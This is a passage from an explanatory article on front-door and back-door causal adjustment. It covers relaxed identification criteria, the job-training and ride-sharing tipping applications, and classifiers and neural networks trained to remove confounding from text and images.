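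**Smoking and tar have a common cause.** Suppose that the genotype also makes lungs retain tar from polluted air, so that 95% of carriers and 5% of non-carriers have tar whether they smoke or not. Smoking then has no effect on tar or cancer, and 52.5% of people would get cancer whether everyone smoked or no one did. The estimate of tar's effect on cancer is still correct, because people with the same smoking status also have the same genotype. The front-door formula gives the wrong answer because it treats the difference in tar between smokers and non-smokers as an effect of smoking.

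**Tar and cancer have a common cause other than smoking.** Suppose that half of the smokers and half of the non-smokers work in dusty places, which raises their risk of cancer by 9.5 points. Tar is harmless, but dust makes it more common. All smokers in dusty jobs and 90% of other smokers have tar, as do 10% of non-smokers in dusty jobs and no other non-smokers. Among both smokers and non-smokers, people with tar are then more likely to work in dusty places, so their cancer rate is 5 points higher. Adjusting for smoking does not remove this association, and the formula gives an effect of smoking that does not exist.

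Positivity makes the workplace problem hard to avoid. The formula needs some smokers without tar and some non-smokers with it, so something other than smoking has to influence tar, and it must affect cancer only through tar. Polluted air and dusty work could supply this variation, but they probably also damage the lungs in other ways. A mediator that a neural network computes from X alone, without added noise, does not vary once X is fixed, so it violates positivity.

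### Relaxing the conditions

In *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, Carol Wu and Elina Robeva prove that only one of Pearl's conditions is necessary for the formula, namely that M intercepts every directed path from X to Y. If a directed path avoids M, the formula is wrong for some distribution that fits the graph. In their proof, X affects Y along that path and M has no connection with either, so the formula returns the overall rate P(y) for every value of x and misses the effect.

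The formula can still be correct when the other two conditions are violated, if X or M consists of several variables. Suppose that M contains tar and lung inflammation, that both cause cancer, and that air pollution affects both. The path tar ← pollution → inflammation → cancer is then a back-door path that smoking does not block. This path does not bias the result, because the formula averages over combinations of tar and inflammation, holding inflammation fixed within each combination.

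Similarly, X might contain both smoking and yellow fingers, which smoking causes. The path yellow fingers ← smoking → tar is an open back-door path from X to M, but an intervention on X sets smoking, the common cause, as well as yellow fingers.

Wu and Robeva propose a weaker criterion with two parts:

- No back-door path from X to M is open.
- After adjusting for M, no path that leaves X through an outgoing arrow, and does not return to X, is open all the way to Y.

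The second part replaces two of Pearl's conditions, the interception of directed paths and the blocking of back-door paths from M to Y. Wu and Robeva show that this part is also necessary, because if it fails, the formula gives the wrong answer for some distribution with the same graph. In their example, X and Y are independent fair coins, and M copies X, copies Y, is set to 0, or is set to 1, each with probability 1/4. Setting X to 0 leaves the probability that Y is 0 at 1/2, but the formula gives 8/15. In this example, the outcome influences the supposed mediator, as it would if early tumours made lungs retain tar.

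The example with inflammation meets the new criterion, but the one with yellow fingers still does not, because the criterion keeps Pearl's ban on open back-door paths from X to M. The criterion therefore does not cover every case in which the formula works. With a single treatment and a single mediator that the treatment affects, it reduces to Pearl's original conditions, so it does not justify using the formula when smoking has a direct effect on cancer or in the case of dusty workplaces.

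**Conditional front-door adjustment.** If researchers have measured the troublesome common causes, they can adjust for them. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Inference with Conditional Front-Door Adjustment and Identifiable Variational Autoencoder*, give the example of age, which may affect smoking, tar and cancer. Age opens a back-door path from smoking to tar and another from tar to cancer, so the standard criterion fails. The conditional criterion still requires M to intercept every directed path from X to Y. But it allows a set of measured variables Z to block the back-door paths from X to M, and X and Z together to block those from M to Y. The formula becomes:

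P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z) Σ_m P(m | x, z) Σ_x' P(y | x', m, z) P(x' | z)

This applies the front-door formula within each age group and then averages the results over the population's age distribution. The unmeasured genotype may still affect smoking and cancer, but not tar. Positivity is harder to satisfy, because each age group needs its own smokers without tar and non-smokers with tar. Xu and colleagues then train a neural network that infers an unmeasured mediator from indirect signs such as sputum tests.

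The hardest case is a hidden cause of smoking, tar and cancer, like the genotype that also makes lungs retain tar. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (Guo, Wen and Shpitser, 2026) notes that this cause could serve as Z in the conditional formula if it were measured. The paper shows that when it isn't, two proxies for it (measured variables that carry information about it) can be enough.

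A small example shows how this works. Take people with the same smoking and tar status, and suppose that the proxies are a family history of cancer and a marker in the blood. Among people with a family history, 24% get cancer and 65% have the marker. Among the others, 14% get cancer and 40% have the marker. We look for two numbers, a for people with the marker and b for people without it, whose average matches the cancer rate in both groups:

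0.65a + 0.35b = 0.24

0.40a + 0.60b = 0.14

The solution is a = 0.38 and b = −0.02. The average of these values in each group equals that group's cancer risk, although they are not probabilities, since b is negative. Suppose that family history is related to the marker and to cancer only through the genotype. Then the two groups differ only in their mix of carriers and non-carriers. Because the average matches the risk in two different mixes, it must also match the risk among carriers and non-carriers separately. If 80% of carriers have the marker, for example, their risk is 0.8 × 0.38 − 0.2 × 0.02 = 30%. We can therefore use a and b in place of the unknown risk for each genotype without knowing anyone's genotype.

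Guo and colleagues call such a substitute a bridge function. One of their three strategies puts two bridge functions, one for cancer and one for tar, into the conditional formula. Another, which they credit to earlier work, builds the second bridge function from the first. The third recovers the joint distribution of all the variables, including the hidden one, up to the labeling of the hidden variable's values.

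All three need the proxies to vary enough with the hidden cause, an assumption called completeness. In the example, the two family-history groups must contain different shares of carriers. A genotype with five variants would need more informative proxies. Guo and colleagues state that completeness is untestable, so researchers have to justify it from knowledge of the subject. They must still assume that smoking affects cancer only through tar.

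### Job training and shared rides

*The Paper of How* (Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler, 2024) says that economists have been reluctant to use the front-door formula because convincing applications are hard to find. It cites Imbens (2020) for this objection and for two criticisms of the smoking example: smoking may cause cancer other than through tar, and a hazardous workplace may cause both tar and cancer. These are the direct effect and the dusty workplaces above, and either is enough to make the formula wrong.

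One reply is that an estimate can be useful even if the conditions fail, as long as its error is smaller than the alternative's. Glynn and Kashin (2018), in *Front-Door Versus Back-Door Adjustment With Unmeasured Confounding*, derived formulas for the bias of front-door estimates so that researchers can compare it with the bias of back-door estimates. They applied the formulas to the National JTPA Study, an evaluation of a job training programme in the United States. The study is a useful test because it includes both a randomised experiment and a comparison group of people outside the experiment.

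Glynn and Kashin (2013), in *Front-door Versus Back-door Adjustment with Unmeasured Confounding*, an earlier talk on the same work, described the design. X is signing up for the programme, M is taking part, and Y is earnings over the following 18 months. Some people who signed up dropped out, but nobody could take part without signing up. That violates positivity, because the data contain no participants who had not signed up. The formula can still estimate the average effect on the people who did sign up, which without covariates is:

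E[Y | signed up] − E[Y | signed up, did not take part]

If 60% of those who signed up took part and earned $12,000 on average, while the dropouts averaged $10,000, the estimate would be 0.6 × $2,000 = $1,200. The calculation does not use data on people who never signed up. Glynn and Kashin conclude that in non-randomised programmes, recording who dropped out may be more important than collecting the earnings of a comparison group.

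A back-door estimate compares the people who signed up with similar people who did not. Suppose that motivation, which nobody measured, raises earnings by $5,000. Suppose also that 60% of the people who signed up are motivated, as are 50% of the dropouts and 20% of the people who never signed up. In Glynn and Kashin's simplified formulas, each bias is the effect of motivation times the difference in the share of motivated people between the groups compared. This gives 0.4 × $5,000 = $2,000 for the back-door estimate and 0.1 × $5,000 = $500 for the front-door estimate. If signing up also helped the dropouts directly, say by $300 through advice at the first interview, the front-door bias would fall to $200.

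So the front-door estimate is better if dropouts resemble the other people who signed up more than outsiders do, and if signing up has little effect by itself. In the JTPA data, the comparison group differed from the experiment's control group mainly in work and earnings histories, which favours a comparison with dropouts. Glynn and Kashin estimated the effect for adult men with nine sets of covariates, ranging from none to age, race, site and earlier earnings together. They concluded that the front-door approach was preferable for these data.

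Bellemare and colleagues describe the front-door estimates as close to the experimental ones but not an exact match. Glynn and Kashin write that the front-door assumptions do not hold for job training. The resulting errors were therefore small in this programme, possibly because they partly cancelled, as in the example with motivation and advice. The formula might do worse in another programme where dropouts differ more from participants.

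Bellemare and colleagues reply to Imbens differently, with an application in which they argue the assumptions do hold. They ask whether agreeing to share an Uber or Lyft ride with a stranger makes passengers tip less. Passengers who agree pay a lower fare, but they share only if the app finds someone going the same way. X is agreeing to share, M is actually sharing, and Y is tipping. Frugality is the main unmeasured confounder, since frugal people are more likely to choose the cheaper ride and less likely to tip.

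The data cover 95.7 million rides in Chicago in 2019:

| Type of ride | Rides | Average charge | Share with a tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not agree to share | 77.0 million | $13.39 | 20.4% |
| Agreed, rode alone | 5.6 million | $9.36 | 9.2% |
| Agreed, shared | 13.1 million | $9.83 | 8.6% |

The table already suggests the answer. Passengers who agreed to share tipped much less often than those who did not, but those who agreed tipped at similar rates whether or not they ended up sharing.

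The analysis uses two linear regressions. One estimates how much agreeing raises the probability of sharing, and the other estimates how much sharing changes tipping among passengers who made the same choice. The product of the two coefficients is the front-door estimate. In Pearl's smoking data, the same method gives 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. Both regressions control for the fare and for every combination of starting area, destination area and two-hour period in the year, so this is a conditional front-door adjustment. The controls account for events such as the end of a baseball game, which could affect the demand for rides, the traffic and the tips at once.

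With these controls, passengers who agreed to share were 6.3 points less likely to tip. Agreeing raised the probability of sharing by 67.7 points, and sharing lowered the probability of a tip by 1.15 points. Multiplying these effects gives a front-door estimate of a 0.8-point reduction, about an eighth of the original difference. The estimated reduction in the size of the tip similarly falls from 5.5% to 0.6%, or from 9.0% to 1.1% when the tip is measured as a share of the fare. Since nobody can share without having agreed to, these are effects on the passengers who agreed, as in the job training study.

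The remaining 5.5 points are the difference in tipping between passengers who agreed to share and those who did not, with sharing held fixed. Bellemare and colleagues attribute this difference to frugality. We cannot confirm this from the data, just as we cannot tell from Pearl's data whether the 80-point difference between smokers and non-smokers is due to a genotype or to smoking itself. If agreeing to share affects tips other than through sharing, part of the 5.5 points is an effect of agreeing.

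The fare is the most obvious other route, because agreeing to share lowers the fare and many people tip a percentage of it. The choice determines which of two prices a passenger pays, although Bellemare and colleagues argue that the fare is a reason for agreeing and not a consequence of it, since passengers see both prices before they choose. The average charges in the table suggest that passengers who agreed got the lower price whether or not they found a match. Controlling for the fare blocks this route, but the estimate is then the effect of agreeing to share at a given fare, which leaves out any reduction in tips that comes from paying less.

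The case for the other assumptions is stronger. According to Uber's terms of use, an algorithm matches passengers based on the time of day, the number of requests and the supply of drivers. Matching does not require information about who is frugal, so whether a passenger found a match may be close to random among those who agreed to share on the same route in the same two hours. There is no comparable argument for smoking and tar, because nobody designed the process that leaves tar in some lungs and not in others. However, there was no experiment on shared rides to compare the estimate with, so the study shows that the formula can be used with real data, but not whether the estimate was right.

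Bellemare and colleagues expect the formula to be most useful in cases like this one, where people choose X for unrecorded reasons but chance or an algorithm largely determines M. They suggest, for example, estimating the effect of a criminal record on employment, with the result of a background check as the mediator. Background checks sometimes miss a record and sometimes report one that does not exist, so all four combinations of X and M occur and positivity holds. For the formula to apply, the errors would have to be unrelated to a person's job prospects, and employers would have to learn of the record only through the check, although a gap in the applicant's work history after a prison sentence could also reveal it.

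## Classifiers trained on reweighted images and text

In the kidney stone, smoking and ride-sharing examples, the outcome fits in one column of a table. An image or text contains thousands of values, too many to tabulate how often each version occurs. Several researchers have therefore kept an ordinary classifier and applied the adjustment formulas to its training data or to the last step of its prediction. These classifiers predict a label from an image or text, often against the causal direction, so the formulas below name the variables in words rather than as X and Y.

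### Averaging out a recorded confounder

Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, predicted whether Twitter users lived in New York or Los Angeles from the words in their tweets. Gender is the confounder, because it affects people's choice of words and may be associated with the city in a particular sample. The classifier is a logistic regression with an input for each of about 22,000 words, and training adds the user's gender as an extra input. At prediction time the gender is unknown, so the program computes one prediction as if the user were a man and another as if the user were a woman. It then averages them by each gender's share of the training data:

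Σ_gender P(city | text, gender) P(gender)

Suppose that half of the users are women, that 90% of the men and 10% of the women live in New York, and that 40% of women and 10% of men use the word "makeup", whichever city they live in. Then 80% of the people who use the word are women, and 26% live in New York, so an ordinary classifier learns to treat "makeup" as a sign of Los Angeles. With gender as an input, the probability of New York is 10% for women and 90% for men, with or without the word. The adjusted classifier averages these probabilities as in the umbrella calculation, using the gender shares among all users (0.5 and 0.5) instead of the shares among people who use the word (0.8 and 0.2), and gets 50%. If most women in the next sample live in New York, the ordinary classifier will be wrong about most of those who use the word, while the adjusted one will ignore the word.

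To test the method, Landeiro and Culotta drew training and test samples from 6,000 users and varied the share of men who lived in New York from 10% to 90%. The accuracy of ordinary logistic regression fell from 85% to 60% as the link between gender and city differed more between the two samples. Adjustment raised accuracy from 60% to 81% in one setting, but lowered it by about 2 points when the link was the same in both samples.

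These results come from a strengthened version of the adjustment that records gender as 10 instead of 1. Regularisation penalises large coefficients, so ordinary training tends to spread the influence of gender over many gendered words. With a larger input value, a small coefficient on gender can have the same effect. In the most extreme shifts, the strengthened version beat ordinary logistic regression by about 20 points and the plain adjustment by about 15, so most of the gain came from changing how strongly gender is regularised, which is not part of the back-door formula.

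In a logistic regression without interaction terms, changing the gender input shifts every user's score by the same amount, so averaging over gender ranks users in the same order as treating them all as men would. Averaging only affects where the boundary between the two cities falls. The robustness comes from the word coefficients the model learns when gender is among its inputs.

The benefit was smaller for film reviews, as only 18% of the films were horror films. The label was the reviewer's sentiment, and the confounder was whether the film was a horror film. Across both datasets, the strengthened version was significantly more accurate than ordinary logistic regression in 19 comparisons, significantly less accurate in 8, and not clearly different in 5.

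A third dataset shows what happens without positivity. The task was to identify a Canadian politician's party from speeches, with membership of the governing party as the confounder. In the older of two parliaments, every Liberal belonged to the governing party and every Conservative to the opposition. In the later one the roles were reversed, so the old speeches included no examples of a governing Conservative. With only five training examples from the new parliament, the best method was to discard most of the old data so that all four combinations of party and role were equally common. The adjusted classifier performed better than this method once there were 58 new examples.

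Shifts of this kind also occur gradually. *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2018) predicts the party of members of the US Congress from their tweets, with healthcare as a confounding topic. The classifiers were trained on tweets from late 2013 and tested on tweets from 2014 to 2016, over which the correlation between party and topic changed by up to 0.4. At that extreme, the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of ordinary logistic regression fell from 0.785 to 0.64, while the adjusted classifier scored about 8 points higher.

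The extended study also found two cases in which adjustment failed to help. When the experimenters deliberately mislabeled some users' gender, the adjusted classifier lost much of its robustness. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, had already reported that standard adjustment is ineffective when a program has to predict the confounder and makes errors. Their method first estimates how strongly the confounder is correlated with the label, then revises the predictions to match that estimate. In the other case, adjusting for the gender of Yelp reviewers slightly reduced accuracy. Gender hardly affected the wording of these reviews, so there was little confounding to remove, and the extra input encouraged overfitting.

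Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, applied backdoor adjustment to 4,405 clinical notes, with drug abuse as the label and the source of the note as the confounder. Drug abuse appeared in 41% of notes from the University of Washington and 20% of those from MIMIC, an intensive-care database, probably because the two sources had selected patients differently. In the training samples, the shares were 50% for the University of Washington and 20% for MIMIC. When the test data contained many more positive notes from MIMIC, adjustment improved the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.02 to 0.04 with word inputs. With Sentence-BERT, a network that turns each note into a vector of 384 numbers, the gain was 0.04 to 0.06 at the most extreme shift in this direction.

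When the test data instead contained even more positive notes from Washington, adjustment reduced the score by 0.01 to 0.02 with either kind of input. The style of a Washington note still predicted drug abuse in these data, so a classifier that ignored it lost useful evidence.

### Causal bootstrapping

Averaging out a confounder requires a classifier that takes the confounder as an input. Little and Badawy (2019), in *Causal bootstrapping*, change the training data instead, so that any classifier can learn from them. The standard bootstrap draws records from a dataset at random, with replacement. Causal bootstrapping draws them with unequal probabilities, chosen so that the new sample resembles data from an experiment in which someone set the label.

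For a recorded confounder z, the weights come from rewriting the back-door formula:

P(image | do(label)) = Σ_z P(image | label, z) P(z) = Σ_z P(image, label, z) / P(label | z)

The last expression contains the distribution of the recorded data, divided by P(label | z). To simulate a label, the program therefore draws from the records with that label, with probabilities proportional to 1 / P(label | z). The factors 1 / P(label | z) are the inverse propensity weights from the kidney stone example.

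If the confounder is hidden but there is a suitable mediator m, the same steps apply to the front-door formula. Let label′ be the label in the original record:

P(image | do(label)) = Σ_m Σ_label′ P(image, label′, m) × P(m | label) / P(m | label′)

Each record, whatever its own label, now gets the weight P(m | label) / P(m | label′). When the program draws an image, it attaches the simulated label, which may differ from the recorded one. This is valid if the front-door conditions hold, because the label then affects the image only through the mediator. Neither set of weights requires estimating the distribution of images, which would be infeasible with thousands of pixels.

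Little and Badawy tested the method with simple classifiers, linear discriminant analysis for the simulated points and random forests for the rest. The table gives accuracy in per cent on test data with the same confounding as the training data, and on test data in which the confounder was unrelated to the label:

| Data and formula | Ordinary training: same confounding | Ordinary training: no confounding | Resampled training: same confounding | Resampled training: no confounding |
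|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated points, back-door | 97 | 73 | 95 | 91 |
| Digits, back-door | 96 | 58 | 97 | 93 |
| Voices, back-door | 90 | 57 | 73 | 69 |
| Simulated points, front-door | 98 | 50 | 85 | 84 |
| Digits, front-door | 94 | 52 | 94 | 86 |

The digits are handwritten 2s and 6s with brightness as the confounder, as in Mao and Little's example. In the front-door version, the mediator is the digit shown in the image, which the label determines with 95% reliability, so no classifier could exceed 95% accuracy on the unconfounded test. For the simulated points in the front-door test, the highest possible accuracy is about 85%, and the resampled classifier came close to it.

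The voice recordings come from people with and without Parkinson's disease in three laboratories, in the United States, Turkey and Spain. The experimenters strengthened the confounding by resampling, so that 90% of the healthy recordings came from one laboratory and 90% of the Parkinson's recordings from another. A classifier trained in the ordinary way was 90% accurate on data with the same pattern but only 57% accurate on data without it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Causal bootstrapping raised the 57% to 69%, a smaller gain than for the artificial images.

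Gowda, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps*, repeated the test with deep networks. One task was to detect atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in chest X-rays from hospitals in Boston and Stanford. In the most confounded training data, 95% of the positive scans came from one hospital and 95% of the negative ones from the other. The table shows the AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen positive scan a higher score than a negative one, so that 0.5 corresponds to guessing:

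| Training | Hospital unrelated to disease | Link reversed | Scans from a third source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, image only | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary, image and hospital as inputs | 0.59 | 0.08 | not applicable |
| Upsampling to balance the hospitals | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Causal bootstrapping, hospital recorded | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Causal bootstrapping, hospital hidden | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

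The ordinary network's AUC of 0.09 means that it ranked the scans almost exactly backwards, because it had learned to recognise the hospital. Supplying the hospital as an input did not solve the problem, because that network still used each test scan's true hospital and the link between hospital and disease in the training data. Landeiro and Culotta's method avoids this by giving every text the same mixture of confounder values at prediction time.

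When the hospital was recorded, upsampling, which repeats scans until the hospitals are balanced, did as well as causal bootstrapping. Causal bootstrapping had an advantage only when the hospital was not recorded, which made upsampling impossible. But in that test the experimenters simulated the mediator, so the front-door conditions held by design. Gowda and colleagues also found that ordinary networks relied more on the confounder when the task was harder, which suggests that confounding is most dangerous for subtle diagnoses.

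### Extreme weights and effective sample size

The smoking data show how unequal front-door weights can be. To simulate a population in which everyone smokes, each of the 400 smokers gets a weight of 1. Each of the 20 non-smokers with tar gets 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and each of the 380 non-smokers without tar gets 0.05 / 0.95, about 0.05. The weighted cancer rate is 54.75%, as before, but the 20 non-smokers with tar make up nearly half of the simulated population.

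A common measure of the information left after weighting is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision:

(Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

For the smoking data, the effective sample size is 800² / 7,621, or about 84 records. The back-door weights in the kidney stone example vary much less, so the 350 patients who had open surgery have an effective sample size of about 256.

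The effective sample size falls as the mediator follows the label more closely. With 800 records, two equally common labels and a mediator that matches the label 80% of the time, the largest weight is 4 and the effective sample size is 376. With a 99% match, the largest weight is 99 and the effective sample size is 16. However, a looser match also limits accuracy, because once the confounding is removed, the image carries information about the label only through the mediator. With an 80% match, accuracy cannot exceed 80%. The digit experiment and the X-ray experiment with a hidden hospital both used a 95% match, so their largest weight is 19, the same as in the smoking data.

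Repeated copies cause a further problem for neural networks, which can memorise individual images. If copies of one image appear in both the training and test sets, the measured accuracy will be too high. Little and Badawy recommend splitting the data so that no original record appears in both sets. They also suggest adding random variation to each copy, but warn that with high-dimensional data the altered copies may differ substantially from real records unless the sample is large.

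### Mechanism learning

Mao and Little use "mechanism learning" to mean training a classifier on data from the front-door version of causal bootstrapping. The "mechanism" is the mediator between label and image. The original 2024 version trained on resampled records. A November 2025 revision added Gaussian mixture models, which describe data as a blend of bell-shaped clusters. These models take the causal weights into account and generate new examples, so training does not have to repeat the same images, but the new examples add no information. In the smoking data, the shape of the clusters would still depend heavily on the same 20 people.

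The 2024 version reported four experiments. The first three rows below give accuracy, and the last gives the typical size of the prediction error, so lower is better there:

| Data and model | Ordinary training: confounded test | Ordinary training: non-confounded test | Mechanism learning: confounded test | Mechanism learning: non-confounded test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated points, support vector machine | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
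| Digits, nearest neighbours | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Brain scans, convolutional network | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Simulated numbers, linear regression | 0.77 | 1.08 | 2.00 | 0.79 |

The results for points and digits are the most convincing because the experimenters generated the non-confounded test data independently of the method. For the points, the best possible accuracy without confounding is about 86%, so mechanism learning recovered more than half of the accuracy that ordinary training had lost.

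The regression test is less informative because its test data do not come from the interventional distribution that the method simulates. Intervening on the target would remove the confounder's influence on the target but keep its influence on the input. In the test data, the confounder still affects the target but not the input.

The brain scans are the only real data. They come from 82 patients, and the label is one of five types of haemorrhage or "none". The mechanism is the region of bleeding, which two radiologists marked on each slice and a separate network compressed to ten numbers. Nobody had scans without confounding, so Mao and Little built the non-confounded test set with the resampling method they used for training.

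Resampling can attach a new diagnosis to a scan, which weakens the comparison in the table because the ordinary network learned the recorded diagnoses. Some of its drop from 91% to 64% could come from the changed labels rather than from reliance on a confounder. The revised version has a similar limitation, because its test set comes from its own fitted mixtures. A fairer test would use independently diagnosed scans from another hospital, like the third source of X-rays in Gowda and colleagues' experiment.

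The marked regions are also unlikely to meet the front-door conditions. Every slice with a haemorrhage has a marked region and no other slice does, so positivity fails between normal and abnormal slices. Reweighting with the exact weights would therefore never exchange scans between the two groups, and any confounding between them would remain. The radiologists marked the regions by looking at the scans, so if image quality affected where they drew the outlines, the scan would be a cause of the supposed mediator.

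### What the adjusted classifiers estimate

Landeiro and Culotta take their averaging formula from Pearl's expression for P(label | do(text)), but they explicitly reject a causal reading of the result. Living in New York leads people to write "Brooklyn", but changing their text wouldn't change where they live, so P(city | do(text)) is just the city's base rate. Similarly, editing a scan doesn't change the probability of disease. The classifier's output varies with the words, so it must be estimating a different quantity.

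Causal bootstrapping instead simulates P(text | do(label)), which the classifier inverts using Bayes' rule. The two methods can give different predictions even with unlimited data.

In the earlier sample, 90% of the men and 10% of the women live in New York. Suppose 30% of New Yorkers and 5% of Angelenos write "Brooklyn", regardless of gender. Among people who use the word, 98% of the men and 40% of the women are New Yorkers. Landeiro and Culotta's formula averages these to 69%. Causal bootstrapping with equal label shares gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or 86%, which is the correct probability in a population where gender and city are unrelated.

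The averaged prediction is lower because P(city | text, gender) still depends on how many men and women lived in each city in the training data. If gender and city had been unrelated in that data, it would also have been 86%. Both methods still classify the user as a New Yorker, and both return 50% for "makeup". An averaged classifier can therefore have stable accuracy under a shift while its probabilities are wrong, which matters if a doctor or another program uses them to weigh risks.

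Even the bootstrapped probability is correct only for a population in which the confounder and the label are unrelated. If 90% of the women at the new site live in New York, a woman there who writes "Brooklyn" has a 98% probability of living in New York, not 86%. Someone who knows the user's gender and P(city | gender) at the new site can calculate this by combining that distribution with P(text | city, gender) from the old data.

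## Neural networks that estimate the formulas directly

Causal bootstrapping changes the training data but not the classifier. Other researchers have trained neural networks to compute the adjustment formulas directly. These networks predict an outcome Y after someone sets X, even when X, Z or M is an image or a long list of measurements.

The obvious approach is to fit a model for each factor in the formula, insert the fitted values and add up the terms, which gives the plug-in estimate. For the smoking data, the front-door sum has four terms. But if the mediator M were a black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels, it would have 2^4096 possible values, and P(m | x) would have to give a probability for each. In *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional*, Breum, Rytgaard and colleagues (2026) cite the difficulties of estimating the mediator's density and integrating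 over it as reasons to look for other methods.

The back-door formula is easier to estimate if we only want the average outcome. Outcome regression, as in the kidney stone example, averages predictions over the recorded values of Z, so it needs no model of how likely each value is. This shortcut doesn't work for the front-door formula when X is an image, because the average over M has to follow P(m | x) and the data contain at most one record with that exact x.

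### Neural mean embeddings

Xu and Gretton (2022), in *A Neural Mean Embedding Approach for Back-door and Front-door Adjustment*, avoid estimating the density by modeling the expected outcome as a weighted sum of features of m. For example, if the expected outcome is 10 + 2m + 0.5m², its average over any distribution of m is 10 plus twice the average of m plus half the average of m², so calculating it requires only those two averages rather than the whole density. A regression network learns to predict the average of each feature for a given x.

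The back-door version has three steps:

1. Two networks turn x and z into lists of features, φ_X(x) and φ_Z(z). The prediction of y is a weighted sum of all products of one feature of x and one feature of z. Training adjusts the networks and the weights together to minimise the squared error.
2. Average φ_Z(z) over all records.
3. Put this average into the weighted sum in place of φ_Z(z), along with φ_X(x) for the x of interest.

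For the whole population, this gives the same answer as averaging the model's predictions, so it is ordinary outcome regression. The product form becomes useful for the narrower question of how cases that actually had x′ would have turned out with x. The average must then be taken over P(z | x′), so Xu and Gretton train another network to predict φ_Z(z) from x′.

The front-door version needs such a network even for the whole population:

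1. Fit the same kind of model to predict y from x and m, with features φ_X(x) and φ_M(m).
2. Average φ_X(x) over all records. This replaces the sum over x′ in the formula.
3. Train a network f to predict φ_M(m) from x. This replaces the sum over m.
4. Combine the two results with the weights w from the first step:

E[Y | do(x)] ≈ w · [ (1/n) Σ_i φ_X(x_i) ⊗ f(x) ]

Here ⊗ stands for the list of all products of a feature from one set and a feature from the other. In the smoking data, two features are enough, one for being a smoker and one for having tar. The expression 0.90 − 0.80 × smoker + 0.05 × tar fits the four cancer rates exactly, without a product term. The average of "smoker" over all records is 0.5, and the average of "tar" among smokers is 0.95. Substituting these averages gives 0.90 − 0.40 + 0.0475 = 0.5475, as before.

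An earlier method by Singh and colleagues took its features from a fixed mathematical family (a kernel). Xu and Gretton's networks learn their features from the data, which should help with images. Xu and Gretton prove that the estimates converge to the true values if the networks can represent the true functions and every combination of x and z is likely enough to occur. With discrete variables, the error bound shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many records. If X and Z are one continuous number each, the bound shrinks like n^(−1/8), and halving it takes 256 times as many. It shrinks even more slowly with more dimensions, so the theorem offers no practical guarantee for images.

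The evidence for images comes from simulations with dSprites, a collection of 64-by-64 pictures of simple shapes. X is a picture of a shape whose position varies. In the back-door test, Z is a pair of noisy measurements of two hidden confounders, and Y depends on the pixels and the confounders. Across ten datasets of 5,000 records, the new method had the lowest squared error, beating the kernel method and RieszNet, a network that also learns weights similar to inverse propensity weights. In the front-door test, M is a single number computed from the picture, plus noise. This test compared the new method only with the kernel method, and the new method again had the lower error.

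Both tests depend heavily on extrapolation. In the back-door simulation, Z determines the shape's position exactly, so pictures with the same z differ only in pixel noise. The formula therefore averages over combinations of z and position that never appear in the data. In the front-door simulation, the picture almost determines M, which creates a similar problem. The network probably did well because the effects of the picture and the confounders add up in the simulated outcome, which makes outcomes for unseen combinations easy to predict. Neither test used an image as Z or M.

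On a standard benchmark without images, based on 747 premature infants and 25 covariates, the method's average error was 0.117, compared with 0.110 for the doubly robust version of RieszNet and 0.166 for the kernel method.

### Variational back-door adjustment

If Y is an image, an average outcome may be of little use, since the average of many X-rays is a blur. *High Dimensional Causal Inference with Variational Backdoor Adjustment* (Israel, Grover and Van den Broeck, 2023) instead estimates the probability of a particular y. Averaging P(y | x, z) over random draws of z is unreliable when Z has many dimensions, because almost every draw makes the given y practically impossible and the estimate depends on the few that don't.

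Their method trains an extra network, the encoder q(z | x, y), to propose values of z that fit the given x and y. A correction for this selective sampling gives a lower bound:

log P(y | do(x)) ≥ E_q [ log P(z) + log P(y | x, z) − log q(z | x, y) ]

Israel and colleagues first fit the models of P(z) and P(y | x, z) and the encoder separately to the recorded data. They then freeze the first two and train only the encoder to raise the bound. Training all three together on the bound, as is usual for variational autoencoders, can undo the adjustment, because the networks can lower the loss by fitting the observed pairs of x and y while ignoring the recorded z. Israel and colleagues prove that for some causal models the result of this joint training is log P(y | x), the observational predictor.

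The method's accuracy could be checked only on simulated linear data with Gaussian noise, where a formula gives the right answer. There it beat random sampling, by a wider margin in higher dimensions. For handwritten digits and X-rays there were no true values, so the comparisons were only qualitative. The method returns only a bound on the probability. If the gap between the bound and the probability is larger for one treatment than for another, comparing the bounds could rank the treatments wrongly.

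### Debiased front-door learners

When an estimate combines several fitted models, errors in each model affect the result. In *Debiased Front-Door Learners for Heterogeneous Effects*, Jung (2025) notes that Xu and Gretton's method does not correct for these errors and proposes two front-door methods that do. Both methods estimate how the effect of X varies with the covariates Z.

The first, the FD-DR-Learner, carries the idea of doubly robust estimation over to the front-door formula. It needs three fitted models: the expected outcome μ(x, m, z), the probability of the mediator q(m | x, z) and the propensity score e(x | z). For each record i and each treatment x, it computes an adjusted outcome with three parts:

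- **Plug-in prediction:** Σ_m μ(x_i, m, z_i) q(m | x, z_i)
- **Correction for the outcome model:** [q(m_i | x, z_i) / q(m_i | x_i, z_i)] × [y_i − μ(x_i, m_i, z_i)]
- **Correction for the mediator model:** [1(x_i = x) / e(x | z_i)] × [r(m_i, z_i) − Σ_m r(m, z_i) q(m | x_i, z_i)]

where r(m, z) = Σ_x′ μ(x′, m, z) e(x′ | z). The first correction uses the same weights as causal bootstrapping with a mediator, and the second uses inverse propensity weights. A final regression then predicts the difference between the adjusted outcomes for the two treatments from z. Jung fits the three models on one part of the data and runs the final regression on another, so that overfitting in the first stage does not carry over.

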